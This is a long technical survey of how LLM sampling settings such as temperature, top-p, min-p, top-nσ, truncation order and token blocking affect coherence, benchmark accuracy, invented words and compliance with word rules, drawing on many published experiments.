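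A language model's coherence ratings may be unreliable, but the pattern also appears on tasks scored by fixed rules. On tasks such as converting a web page into a table, the score with top-p fell from 29% at temperature 1 to 13% at 1.5, while the score with top-nσ went from 29% to 28%. On competition mathematics, scores with top-p fell at even lower temperatures. Between 1.0 and 1.3, the score for six reasoning models fell from 37.5% to 27.4% with top-p 0.95 but stayed at about 40% with top-nσ.

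The methods score nearly the same at temperature 1, with some exceptions. On questions about documents of up to 120,000 tokens, top-nσ scored 39.5% and top-p 36.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. On the structured tasks, top-k already trailed top-p at temperature 1, scoring 24% against 29%.

### Is the size of the set to blame?

Roush and colleagues also tried 22 settings of the various rules on eight models, at temperatures from 0.7 to 3. Across the 133 combinations of setting and temperature with per-step logs, text tended to be judged worse when the typical number of tokens in the set was larger (a rank correlation of −0.77, where −1 would mean that a larger set always went with a lower score). No combination gave usable text when that number was above roughly 100.

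Stricter settings of the same rule mostly raised the temperature at which scores collapsed. Every top-p setting scored below 1.5 out of 10 by temperature 1.6. Min-p scores collapsed above temperature 1.3 with p = 0.02 and above 1.6 with p = 0.1, but with p = 0.3 they were still above 4 at temperature 2.5. Most rules scored only between 4 and 5 even at temperature 1, because these models write poor long fiction under any sampler. Top-nσ scores stayed level up to temperature 3 when n was 1 or less, but collapsed at larger values of n, which allowed unlikely tokens from the tail.

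The correlation alone can't show that large sets cause bad text. A high temperature enlarges the set, but it also evens out the odds within it, and either change could make the text worse. A fault in an analysis script also left out three of the top-nσ settings. In the table above, min-p had a smaller median set than P-less at temperature 2 but resolved far fewer issues, which set size doesn't explain well. The reason may not show up in the medians, because both rules admit thousands of tokens at some steps.

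To separate the two explanations, Roush and colleagues put truncation before temperature, so that a high temperature could not add tokens to the set. If uneven odds were what kept the text good, it should still have collapsed. Four models wrote 8,000-token stories, with these average scores out of 10:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first | T = 3, truncation first |
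|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Top-k 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

For Top-H, min-p and P-less, the new order prevented the collapse completely, even at temperature 3. This is good evidence that the extra tokens caused the collapse under those rules. The top-k result supports this explanation, because top-k keeps the same 50 tokens in either order and its score did not change.

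Top-p recovered only partly when applied before temperature. At temperature 1, it keeps a median of two tokens but an average of 73, because it includes many unlikely tokens at steps where the model is uncertain. A high temperature then makes those poor tokens nearly as likely as the good ones. Truncating first therefore helps only if the rule is already strict enough at temperature 1.

By default, llama.cpp truncates before it applies temperature, which is the safer order. On the structured tasks at temperature 2, its default truncation settings scored 22% in that order and 8% with temperature first. In other engines, adding min-p may help. vLLM's documentation lists temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. In the example with 100,000 wrong tokens, a min-p of 0.1 would remove all of them at temperature 2 before top-p is applied. The agent results suggest that adding min-p would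 delay the collapse but not prevent it.

Gemma-4-31B did not fit the general pattern. Agents using it resolved about half of the issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule. In stories by this model, top-p still kept a median of one token at that temperature, while for three other models it kept between 28,000 and 143,000. The exception supports the explanation based on set size. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distribution sharp, but they did not test this.

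### Some models fail at 1.3

La Rosa tested thirteen open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, which are closer to normal use than 2. Each model answered 50 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 50 ten-option questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, three times each. Without truncation, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table shows the MMLU-Pro accuracy of the six fragile models, followed by three of the others.

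| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% |

With only 50 questions, the smaller differences are unreliable. Hermes-3 appears to lose 11 points between 0.7 and 1.0, but it scored 43% at both temperatures when La Rosa ran it again. Mistral-7B counts as robust partly because it had little accuracy to lose. The Llama models' collapse is too large to be noise, and Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed in a different engine with its original weights. Post-training seems to matter, since Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model.

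On MMLU-Pro, the share of the fragile models' outputs that hit the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a definite wrong answer fell or stayed level. La Rosa had another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, label a sample of outputs without knowing their temperature. Among the sampled Llama-3.1 outputs that hit the limit, it labelled all eight at temperature 1.3 as gibberish and all eight at 0.7 as sensible reasoning that was cut off.

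Whether scores distinguish gibberish from wrong answers depends on the test. Gibberish on a mathematics problem usually contains a number, which the grading program records as a wrong answer. A drop in accuracy on such a benchmark can therefore look like bad arithmetic when the model has stopped making sense.

Truncation recovered most of the accuracy lost at high temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.3, averaged over several compressed versions, MMLU-Pro accuracy was 7% with no truncation, 16% with top-p 0.95, 27% with top-k 40, 40% with min-p 0.05 and 49% with top-nσ. Applying top-p before temperature raised accuracy from 16% to 38%.

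Truncation did not clearly help models whose accuracy had held up, since they had no lost accuracy to recover. La Rosa compared four truncation rules with plain sampling on six robust models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, which could easily be chance, though there were too few questions to rule out a real gain of up to 9 points. These results help explain why reports of large benefits from min-p, which other researchers dispute, come from temperatures of 1.5 and above. The only model to benefit clearly at 1.0 was Llama-3.1-8B, which had already begun to fail at that temperature. Min-p and top-nσ each raised its MMLU-Pro score by about 11 points.

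Some models tolerate much higher temperatures than others, so no single temperature is a safe limit for all of them. In tests by Ding and colleagues on GSM8K with top-p 0.9, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76% at temperature 1 to 47% at 2 and 2.5% at 3. Qwen3-4B scored 93%, 94% and 92% at the same temperatures and collapsed only at higher ones. To check a model without an answer key, La Rosa suggests running it at 0.7 and at a higher temperature, then comparing how many outputs hit the length limit or lack an answer in the requested form.

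Ding and colleagues also report that a language model acting as judge rated nearly 100% of the text generated with top-p and min-p as incoherent at temperature 2 and above. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, since Llama-3-8B with min-p still solved 63% of GSM8K problems at temperature 2. Perhaps many outputs gave the right answer early and then continued as gibberish.

### From gibberish to invented words

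These experiments measured coherence, correct answers and working code, but none checked words against a dictionary, so the effect of truncation on the number of nonwords is still unmeasured. Gibberish does contain nonwords. One of La Rosa's samples from Llama-3.1-8B includes "auditingippines" and "Taylorart", where the sampler joined pieces of unrelated words. A truncation rule that prevents gibberish should prevent most nonwords of this kind.

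Even a small candidate set may let an isolated nonword into readable text. In the "oceanic" example, the token "ic" had a probability of 0.97 after "ocean", and "s" had 0.01. At temperature 1, both top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.1 keep only "ic". At temperature 2, "s" has slightly more than a tenth of the probability of "ic", just enough to pass min-p's threshold. The set still has only two tokens, but "s" now has a 9% chance of being picked, so "oceansic" is possible again. Choosing the set before applying the temperature would keep "s" out. A judge that scores 1,500-token passages for coherence might well overlook one such word.

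The closest evidence on invented facts comes from a test in which Roush and colleagues hid 16 pairs of keys and values in novels of up to one million tokens and asked models for each value. At temperature 1, all the rules did about equally well. At 1.5, with the longest texts, models retrieved 75% of the values with top-nσ, 59% with top-p and 48% with no truncation. Roush and colleagues think that longer texts made the models less certain, so the looser rules let through more wrong digits. Truncation could help here because the models usually ranked the right digits first, but it can't help when a model ranks a false name first, as with many of the invented packages.

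## Does a lower temperature make a model obey rules about words?

In the few experiments that have tested it, lowering the temperature below 1 made little consistent difference to how well models followed rules about words, while raising it above 1 could make them much worse at it. Low temperatures don't reliably help, partly because they only make the model's top-ranked word more likely, which helps when that word is allowed and hurts when it is forbidden.

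### A single choice between obeying and breaking a rule

Suppose the sampler can draw only two tokens at some step, one that breaks a rule and one that doesn't. If the rule-breaking token has probability v at temperature 1, the odds of a violation are v / (1 − v). Dividing both logits by T raises those odds to the power 1/T:

odds of a violation at temperature T = (v / (1 − v))^(1/T)

A 5% chance of a violation means odds of 1 to 19. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, to 1 to 361, or a chance of about 0.3%. With 20 independent choices like this, a text has no violations 36% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at 0.5. But if the chance of a violation starts at 60%, the same change raises it to 69%, as it did for the false package name.

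| Temperature | Violation chance, 5% case | Whole text obeys, 20 choices in the 5% case | Violation chance, 60% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 74% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 36% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 7% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 2% | 55% |

When a model chooses among more than two tokens, lowering the temperature can make a violation more likely, even if the model would usually obey the rule. Suppose that at temperature 1 the forbidden word has a probability of 30% and seven allowed words have 10% each. At temperature 0.5 the forbidden word's probability rises to 56%, and greedy decoding picks it every time.

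The instruction itself can greatly change the ranking. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports that in the word game Taboo, the model gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched off, complied in 25% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words and in 72% when it did.

Rules that require a word work differently, because a model can use the word at many points in a text and breaks the rule only by finishing without it. The critical choice may therefore be whether to stop or add another clause near the end. If stopping is the most likely option, a lower temperature makes the model more likely to end the text without the word.

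As with invented names, the gains and losses from a lower temperature can cancel over a mixed set of prompts. If half of the choices carry a 5% risk of a violation at temperature 1 and half carry a 60% risk, the average risk is 32.5%. At temperature 0.5 the average is 34.8%, a difference that an experiment could easily miss.

### Ten required words

The most direct test, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, used models that are now old. They gave Llama 2 and GPT models 150 sets of ten words and asked for a sentence containing all the words in each set. They varied temperature and top-p from 0.05 to 1. They also varied top-k from 1 to 500 for the Llama models, but could not do so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

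The sweep measured coverage, the average share of the required words that appeared. For any one model, the best and worst settings differed by at most 4 percentage points. Chance could account for much of that gap, since the sweep compared dozens of settings.

Coverage of the required words was about the same with top-k sampling at k = 1 as at k = 500. With k = 1, the sampler always takes the top-ranked token, so a required word can appear only if each of its tokens ranks first. The required words must therefore have appeared mainly because the instruction moved their tokens to the top of the ranking, and random sampling contributed little.

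The number of required words had a much larger effect. In a separate test with greedy decoding, GPT-3.5 used every required word in 98% of its sentences when there were 3 words, but in only 13% when there were 15. These figures measure full compliance, which falls faster than coverage. If GPT-3.5 missed each word independently, coverage would have dropped from about 99% to 87%. This drop is still three times the largest effect of the sampling settings.

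Coverage also depended on the type of word. When the lists included compound words such as "jellyfish", Llama 2 13B used 35% of the compounds and 74% of the other words, while GPT-4 used 58% and 92%. The models often split a compound in two. Given "courthouse", one model wrote about a basketball player who held a tournament "at the court built beside his house".

With 15 required words, about 96% of Llama 2 7B's sentences missed at least one. Discarding failures and sampling again reduced the error rate only modestly, as we would expect, because five independent attempts with a 4% chance of success each would produce a correct sentence only 18% of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues reduced the error rate to about 3% by asking for a new sentence with just the missing words and merging it with the first, for up to four rounds.

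### What an average can hide

A model can use most of the required words and still break the rule in most of its outputs. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, gave Llama 2 7B sets of three to five words to include in a sentence. When the prompt included one or two worked examples, the model used 74% to 77% of the words, but only 34% to 39% of its sentences contained all of them. This is close to the 35% expected for four-word sets if the model included each word independently with a probability of 0.77 (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35).

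By the same arithmetic, a 4-point difference in coverage could mean a larger difference in full compliance. With ten required words and independent misses, 90% coverage means that 35% of outputs comply fully, and 94% coverage means that 54% do. If coverage rises from 70% to 74%, full compliance rises only from 3% to 5%. The result from Li, Wang and colleagues is therefore compatible with a sizeable effect on full compliance in the stronger models. The result also covers only required words and temperatures no higher than 1.

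Newer models can also score much lower under stricter scoring. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, some of which require or forbid particular words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) expands it with rephrased or otherwise altered versions of each prompt. The top model scored 92.1% on the original prompts but only 71.0% on a measure that requires success on all ten versions of a prompt. The weakest model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. These drops can't be compared directly with the 4 points from sampling settings, because any all-or-nothing score over ten attempts will be lower than an average. They do show that a model that scores well on one wording of the prompts may be less reliable on others.

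### Temperatures above 1

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p set to 0.9. The instruction-following test splits each complex instruction into separate requirements and scores the share that the output meets. GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

Scores hardly changed up to temperature 1. They dropped abruptly between 1.0 and 1.3 for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, between 1.3 and 1.6 for those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for those with 40 to 80 billion. The largest models' scores also fell much less. Li, Sleem and colleagues recommend a temperature below 1 for users who need a model to follow instructions strictly, but found that zero is not always best.

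These drops probably have the same cause as the collapses in coherence described earlier. The experiment ran in vLLM, where a high temperature can let thousands of unlikely tokens through the top-p filter. Incoherent text fails almost any requirement, even if the instruction still strongly affects the logits.

A ban on a word is the exception, because even random text will usually satisfy it. If the temperature were so high that all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, a forbidden word that is a single token would appear in only about 0.4% of 500-token texts. A program that checked only for that word would record 99.6% compliance, while nearly every text would fail a test for required words.

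Li, Sleem and colleagues also varied top-k, top-p and the repetition penalty on three models, but reported only how similar the resulting temperature curves were. For instruction-following, changing top-k or top-p left the shape of the curve much the same, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. But a correlation doesn't show whether scores rose or fell overall. If changing top-k lowered every model's score by 10 points at every temperature, the correlation would still be 1.

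In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature reduced instruction-following even at much lower settings. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits, on IFEval and counted a prompt as a success only if the output followed every instruction in it. Success fell from 81.2% at temperature 1.0 to 72.4% at 1.15. They have not yet published confidence intervals, but IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a drop of 8.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

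This is hard to reconcile with large models holding steady until 1.6, but the two experiments differed in several ways. One used top-p 0.9, which would have removed many unlikely tokens at moderate temperatures, whereas Weidmann and colleagues seem to have raised the temperature without truncation. They also gave no credit for an output that met most, but not all, of its requirements. The experiments also used different models, and the effect of temperature can vary greatly between models. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, some of the models that La Rosa tested lost up to 38 points of accuracy, while others lost at most 10.

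Weidmann and colleagues ran the test to evaluate their own sampling rule, XTC, which makes text more varied by removing the most probable tokens. When at least two tokens have a probability of 10% or more, XTC sometimes discards all of them except the least probable. In the pond example it would remove "ducks", leaving "geese" with 87% of the remaining probability. The table compares two strengths of XTC with the higher temperature. The last column shows the increase in the share of word pairs that were unique within a text.

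| Setting | Prompts with every instruction followed | Increase in variety |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 81.2% | – |
| XTC, at 25% of eligible steps | 80.8% | 8.0% |
| XTC, at 50% of eligible steps | 79.5% | 13.5% |
| Temperature 1.15 | 72.4% | 14.0% |

At the higher strength, XTC made the text about as varied as the higher temperature did, but it lowered the score by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Weidmann and colleagues explain that when an instruction makes one token almost certain, no second token reaches 10%, so XTC does nothing. Temperature changes the probabilities at every step. If this explanation is right, choosing among several likely words barely harms rule-following, and most of the loss at temperature 1.15 came from less likely tokens. Stricter truncation might then have prevented that loss, but they did not test it with the higher temperature on IFEval.

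### Smaller tests that disagree

Three smaller experiments support different temperatures. In a pilot study, *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) found that models became worse at understanding instructions as the temperature rose from zero. One measure fell significantly, but scores for telling appropriate instructions from inappropriate ones hardly changed.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models followed instructions best at intermediate temperatures. It suggests that some variability helps a model capture the details of a complex instruction. A simpler explanation, based on the calculation with seven allowed words, is that greedy decoding always makes the same mistake when the top-ranked token is wrong. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

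*Chandomitra* (2025) reports that greedy decoding did better than plain sampling, top-p and top-k on both metre and meaning when a system wrote Sanskrit verse in a fixed metre. At each step, a program checked which of the 25 most probable tokens fit the metre, and the system either took the best of these or drew one at random. Considering 25 tokens also worked better overall than considering fewer or more. With too few, perhaps none fits the metre, while a longer list includes tokens that fit the metre but not the sentence. Because a program enforced the rule, the result is weak evidence about models that have only an instruction to follow.

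### Can truncation put a required word out of reach?

Truncation can make a suitable word impossible to draw. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) took 100 moderately uncommon English words, including "crimson" and "parcels", and found ten passages containing each word in books published before 1919. They gave each model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the word would survive truncation. A word of several tokens counted as reachable only if every token survived.

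At recommended or similar settings, the models could not have produced between 22% and 57% of the words in any of their ten passages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.7, could have produced the original word in 23% of the 1,000 passages. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-E4B could have done so in only 6%, even at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, the models still could not have produced many of the words in some passages.

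These figures overstate the risk for required words. Nobody had told the models to use "crimson", and such an instruction would normally raise the word's logit. A required word also has to survive truncation at only one suitable position in the text, whereas Awad and colleagues tested a single position in each passage. Li, Wang and colleagues found similar coverage at k = 1 and k = 500, which suggests that tight truncation rarely excludes a word that the prompt has asked for. Truncation could still exclude the word if the instruction raises its logit only slightly.

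### Counting broken rules and invented words together

No published study seems to have varied the sampling settings and counted both nonwords and broken rules. The Spelling Bee experiment by Tuck and Verma counted both, but at fixed settings. None of the 39 combinations of model and reasoning budget produced a word with a letter outside the seven allowed, even though many of the rejected answers were nonwords.

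The models with perfect records included Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature 1.0 when it reasoned before answering, so compliance did not require a low temperature. They also included a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which found no valid words in 51% of the puzzles when it answered without reasoning first. A model this weak would probably use a wrong letter occasionally, so the program that extracted the answers may have dropped some violations.

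The *Word Synchronization Challenge* (2025) describes a game in which two models each name a word per round and try to arrive at the same one within 20 rounds. A model loses if it repeats an earlier word, which the rules forbid, or produces a word that doesn't exist. The game records these two kinds of loss separately, which would suit a temperature experiment, but every match used a temperature of 1.2, so the results can't show whether a lower temperature would have reduced either one.

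No one appears to have repeated the test of required words across temperature, top-p and top-k settings on models released in 2025 or 2026. This may not be possible on some current models because their developers fix the temperature, as Anthropic did for Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning mode.

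## What happens when forbidden words are blocked outright?

Blocking reliably stops the sampler from drawing particular tokens, but it doesn't always keep the word out of the text. The word can still appear through a different sequence of tokens, in an inflected form or misspelled, and a block broad enough to catch every version also removes permitted words. How much blocking harms the text depends mostly on whether the model has a good alternative to the forbidden word.

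### What a block does to the other tokens

As described earlier, a block sets a forbidden token's logit to minus infinity. With A for the set of allowed tokens, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the new probability of an allowed token v as:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w), summed over all tokens w in A

Blocking tokens doesn't change the relative odds of the tokens that are still allowed. If the allowed tokens held a share α of the probability before the block, each becomes 1/α times as likely. Blocking a token with a probability of 1% makes the others about 1.01 times as likely, while blocking one with a probability of 90% makes them ten times as likely. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls α the feasible mass and warns that blocking heavily distorts the model's output when α is small.

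A block also acts too late to change the words that lead up to a forbidden one. Suppose a story about the pond is equally likely to continue with "They threw bread to the" or "They waved to the", and the next word is "ducks" 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. Without a block, only 10% of the texts that avoid "ducks" at that point would begin with the bread. But the block has no effect until "ducks" is a candidate for the next token, so half of the blocked texts begin with the bread and then have to use a less likely word. *Attention Meets Reachability* points out that to avoid this, the engine would have to weight every token by the chance that the rest of the text can still obey the rule.

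### One word, many tokens

The code in vLLM's *logits process* gives a banned word the lowest possible logit if the word is a single token. But "ducks" usually has one token with a leading space and another without, "Ducks" has its own token, and the model can also form the word by joining "duck" and "s". Blocking one of these options leaves the others available, as in the earlier example with "Trump".

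Models sometimes build familiar words from unusual tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, the model produced the same word again from different tokens, such as "unbelievable" from "un", "bel" and "ievable". Nothing forced the models to do this, so a split like this could well be among the most likely outputs once a block removes the usual token.

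Words that need several tokens cause a different problem. For example, "catatonic" may consist of "cat" and "atonic" (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025, *Antislop*). Blocking "cat" removes every word that starts with that token. To spare the other words, an engine can block "atonic" only when it follows "cat", but by then the sampler has already written "cat" and has to continue from there. It may rebuild the forbidden word from smaller pieces or attach an ending that makes a nonword.

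An experiment on mathematics problems suggests that blocking tokens in the middle of words is very harmful. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding and blocked the model's highest-ranked tokens. When they blocked the top two tokens only in the middle of words, accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B solved 1% of the problems this way, but 81% when the blocks applied only at the start of words. Mid-word blocking in this experiment was much harsher than banning a few words, because it affected nearly every multi-token word, but the result is still a good reason to block a forbidden word at its first token.

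Inflections and misspellings are harder to list in advance. A ban on "duck" has to cover "ducks" and "duckling", but a ban on everything that begins with "duck" also blocks "ducked". Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related words.

### When the forbidden word was the obvious choice

Suppose a forbidden word has a probability of 0.90, a good synonym has 0.04, and 6,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.06 equally. Blocking the word makes every other token ten times as likely, so the synonym now has 0.40 and the unsuitable tokens share 0.60. Top-p 0.9 then keeps the synonym and 5,000 of the unsuitable tokens, which leaves a 56% chance of drawing an unsuitable one. Without the block, that chance would have been zero, because top-p would have kept only the forbidden word.

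If the engine applies top-p first, the candidate set contains only the forbidden word. Blocking that word leaves nothing to draw, and the softmax formula would divide zero by zero. An engine must therefore block words before truncating the set or have a fallback for an empty one.

Other settings handle the same step very differently, even though the block comes first in every row:

| Settings after the block | Chance of the synonym | Chance of a tail token |
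|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 44% | 56% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 50 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Temperature 1, min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | 4% | 96% |

Min-p, top-k and a low temperature all work well here because the synonym is still 4,000 times as likely as any single tail token. Top-p does badly because it keeps adding tokens until they total 90% of the probability, however unlikely each one is. If there were no good synonym, none of these settings would help, since even the most likely remaining token would be a poor choice.

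Many low-probability tokens are word fragments, so blocking words while sampling with top-p could produce odd or invented words. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to have counted nonwords with and without a block under different sampling settings.

Blocking a word does the most damage to a model's output when the model would often use that word even if told not to. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. Sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the model still used the word in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Users have the most reason to block these high-probability words, but doing so leaves at most 0.2 of the original probability for all other words.

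Combining an instruction with a block might reduce the damage, though Rana did not test this. For the high-probability words that Qwen avoided, the instruction had cut the average probability from 0.93 to 0.22. Blocking a word at 0.22 makes the alternatives only 1.3 times as likely, compared with 14 times at 0.93. Where the instruction failed, the probability had fallen only from 0.94 to 0.86, and a block would still make the alternatives about seven times as likely.

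Strong models can often still solve a problem when their first-choice words are blocked. Kamijo and colleagues also blocked only the most likely token at the start of every word, then tested each model on mathematics problems it could normally solve. Gemma-3-12B still solved 90% of them, Qwen2.5-7B 48% and Llama-3.1-8B only 16%. Llama often failed because it fell into a loop or never gave an answer. Sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of decoding greedily made little difference to Gemma, which kept 85% of its usual accuracy. Almost all programming tasks failed, because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as "return".

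### Playing Taboo in Italian

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the related words listed on a card, and the others try to guess it. *Don't Say It!*, published in July 2026, had two models write clues of up to 30 words for 194 cards from an Italian edition. It compared interventions at three levels: an instruction in the prompt, blocks on tokens, and a change to the model's internal activity.

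The instruction listed the forbidden words and ruled out any word with the same root. The study tried two blocking methods. The advance block removed every token that was the beginning of a forbidden stem or that began with one. The backtracking block checked the stem of each word after the model finished writing it. If the stem was forbidden, the engine went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position only, and continued from there.

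The advance block removed an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" put "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") on the list, and the block removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

At the deepest level, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The study identified the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word, then pushed the internal activity away from those features as the model generated text.

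The table shows compliance, with the share of clues that leaked the target word in brackets. A leak counted as a failure.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Instruction | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
| Advance block | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
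| Backtracking block | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |
| Internal steering | 55.7% (1.0%) | not tested | not tested |

Both kinds of blocking nearly eliminated the forbidden words, and most of the remaining failures were leaks, in which the model used the target word itself. The prompts didn't tell the models to avoid the target, though a human player would know to. The target may also be one of the most likely words left once a block has removed its closest associates. Leaks were common enough in gpt-oss-20b with reasoning that the instruction did better than either block. Blocking the target too would presumably have removed most of this difference.

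Reasoning appears to have helped the model follow the instruction, since compliance was 97.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without. But the reasoning runs also used a repetition penalty of 1.2, while the others used none. Such a penalty can discourage words that appear in the prompt, as the forbidden words did, so it could account for some of the 25-point gap. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) offers some independent support, having found that reasoning helped models meet precise requirements about words and letters, though it also led them to add explanations or translations that broke other rules.

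The reasoning model's remaining violations were rare. According to the study's text, they were all related forms of forbidden words, but the results table lists an exact forbidden word in 1.0% of clues, which is two cards.

The study also measured how useful the clues were, in part by checking whether the target's first token was among a model's ten most likely next tokens after the clue. When Gemma guessed from its own clues, this happened for 24.7% of clues written without a rule, 11.3% of those written with the instruction, and about 17% of those written with either block. The study suggests that the instruction makes models overcautious and vague, while blocking forces them to find a more precise paraphrase.

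People guessed 38% of the targets from blocked clues and 23% from instructed ones. These percentages correspond to 24 of 63 clues and 15 of 64, so the difference could be chance. Clues that contained the target may also have made guessing easier. Clues written by people worked far better, with 85% to 95% guessed correctly.

Blocking also had side effects. About 6% of the blocked clues that people read switched out of Italian, while instructed clues stayed in it. With internal steering, the figure was 45%. Blocked clues may have switched because foreign words avoid the blocked Italian stems, but the study did not establish this. In one blocked clue, Gemma wrongly described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. Every run used greedy decoding, so none of these errors came from sampling an unlikely token. Sampling with top-p at temperature 1 might have made the results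 worse.

### Writing without the letter "e"

In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e". When they only told the models to avoid "e", the models often deleted the letter from words, turning "behind" into "bhind". The researchers then blocked every token that contained an "e". The finished texts contained none, because however a word with an "e" is split into tokens, at least one of them must contain the letter.

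The best version came from Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had first trained on paraphrases. A grammar checker found about as many mistakes in this version as in the original. Standard dictionaries lacked 36.4% of its words, compared with 35.6% of the words in Fitzgerald's own text. The high figure for the original suggests that the dictionaries lacked many legitimate words, so a small rise in nonwords could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also ran the output through a spelling and grammar checker, which would have removed some nonwords.

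In a test on the first 200 paragraphs, the share of missing words was 35.0% for the full system and 63.2% for a version without the training on paraphrases. This is the closest thing to a measurement of invented words under a block, and it suggests that a model without that training can produce many of them. The test did not include the same model without the block, so it is unclear how much the block contributed.

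The published sample has misspelled names and altered facts. "Buccleuch" became "Buccluich", which avoids the "e", but "Gatsby" also appears as "Gatbsy", even though it has no "e" to avoid. The narrator, who comes back from the East in the novel, comes back to India in the rewritten version.

Banning rarer letters harms the text much less. Banning any one of the 16 least common letters barely changed the text's similarity to the original, while banning all five vowels produced gibberish.

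### Banning overused names and phrases

Language models overuse certain words and phrases, which many people now call slop. Paech and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" in fiction about 85,000 times as often as people do. They compared several ways to remove thousands of such patterns.

Blocking the first token of each banned phrase made the writing much worse. GPT-5, used as the judge, scored the model's normal writing 68 out of 100 for quality. With 8,000 banned patterns, the score fell to 28, and the text was repetitive, incoherent and full of spelling errors. A list that long also blocks a huge number of ordinary words that start with the same tokens. Paech and colleagues considered the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

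An alternative is to wait until a complete banned phrase has appeared, then go back to its first token, lower that token's probability and sample again. This removed every banned pattern with no loss of measured quality, but the repeated attempts reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000. Fine-tuning the model to avoid the patterns removed 83% to 92% of them, with almost no loss of quality and no need to backtrack.

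The backtracking method can also discourage a phrase without banning it completely. With a strength s between 0 and 1, the token's probability changes as follows:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

In an essay about tapestries, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 at some point and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" has about 5% of that probability, so a min-p of 0.1 still excludes it and the sampler picks "Tapestry". If another word had been a reasonable choice, the sampler could have picked it instead. Min-p keeps the ban from forcing a bad replacement, which happened with top-p in the earlier example.

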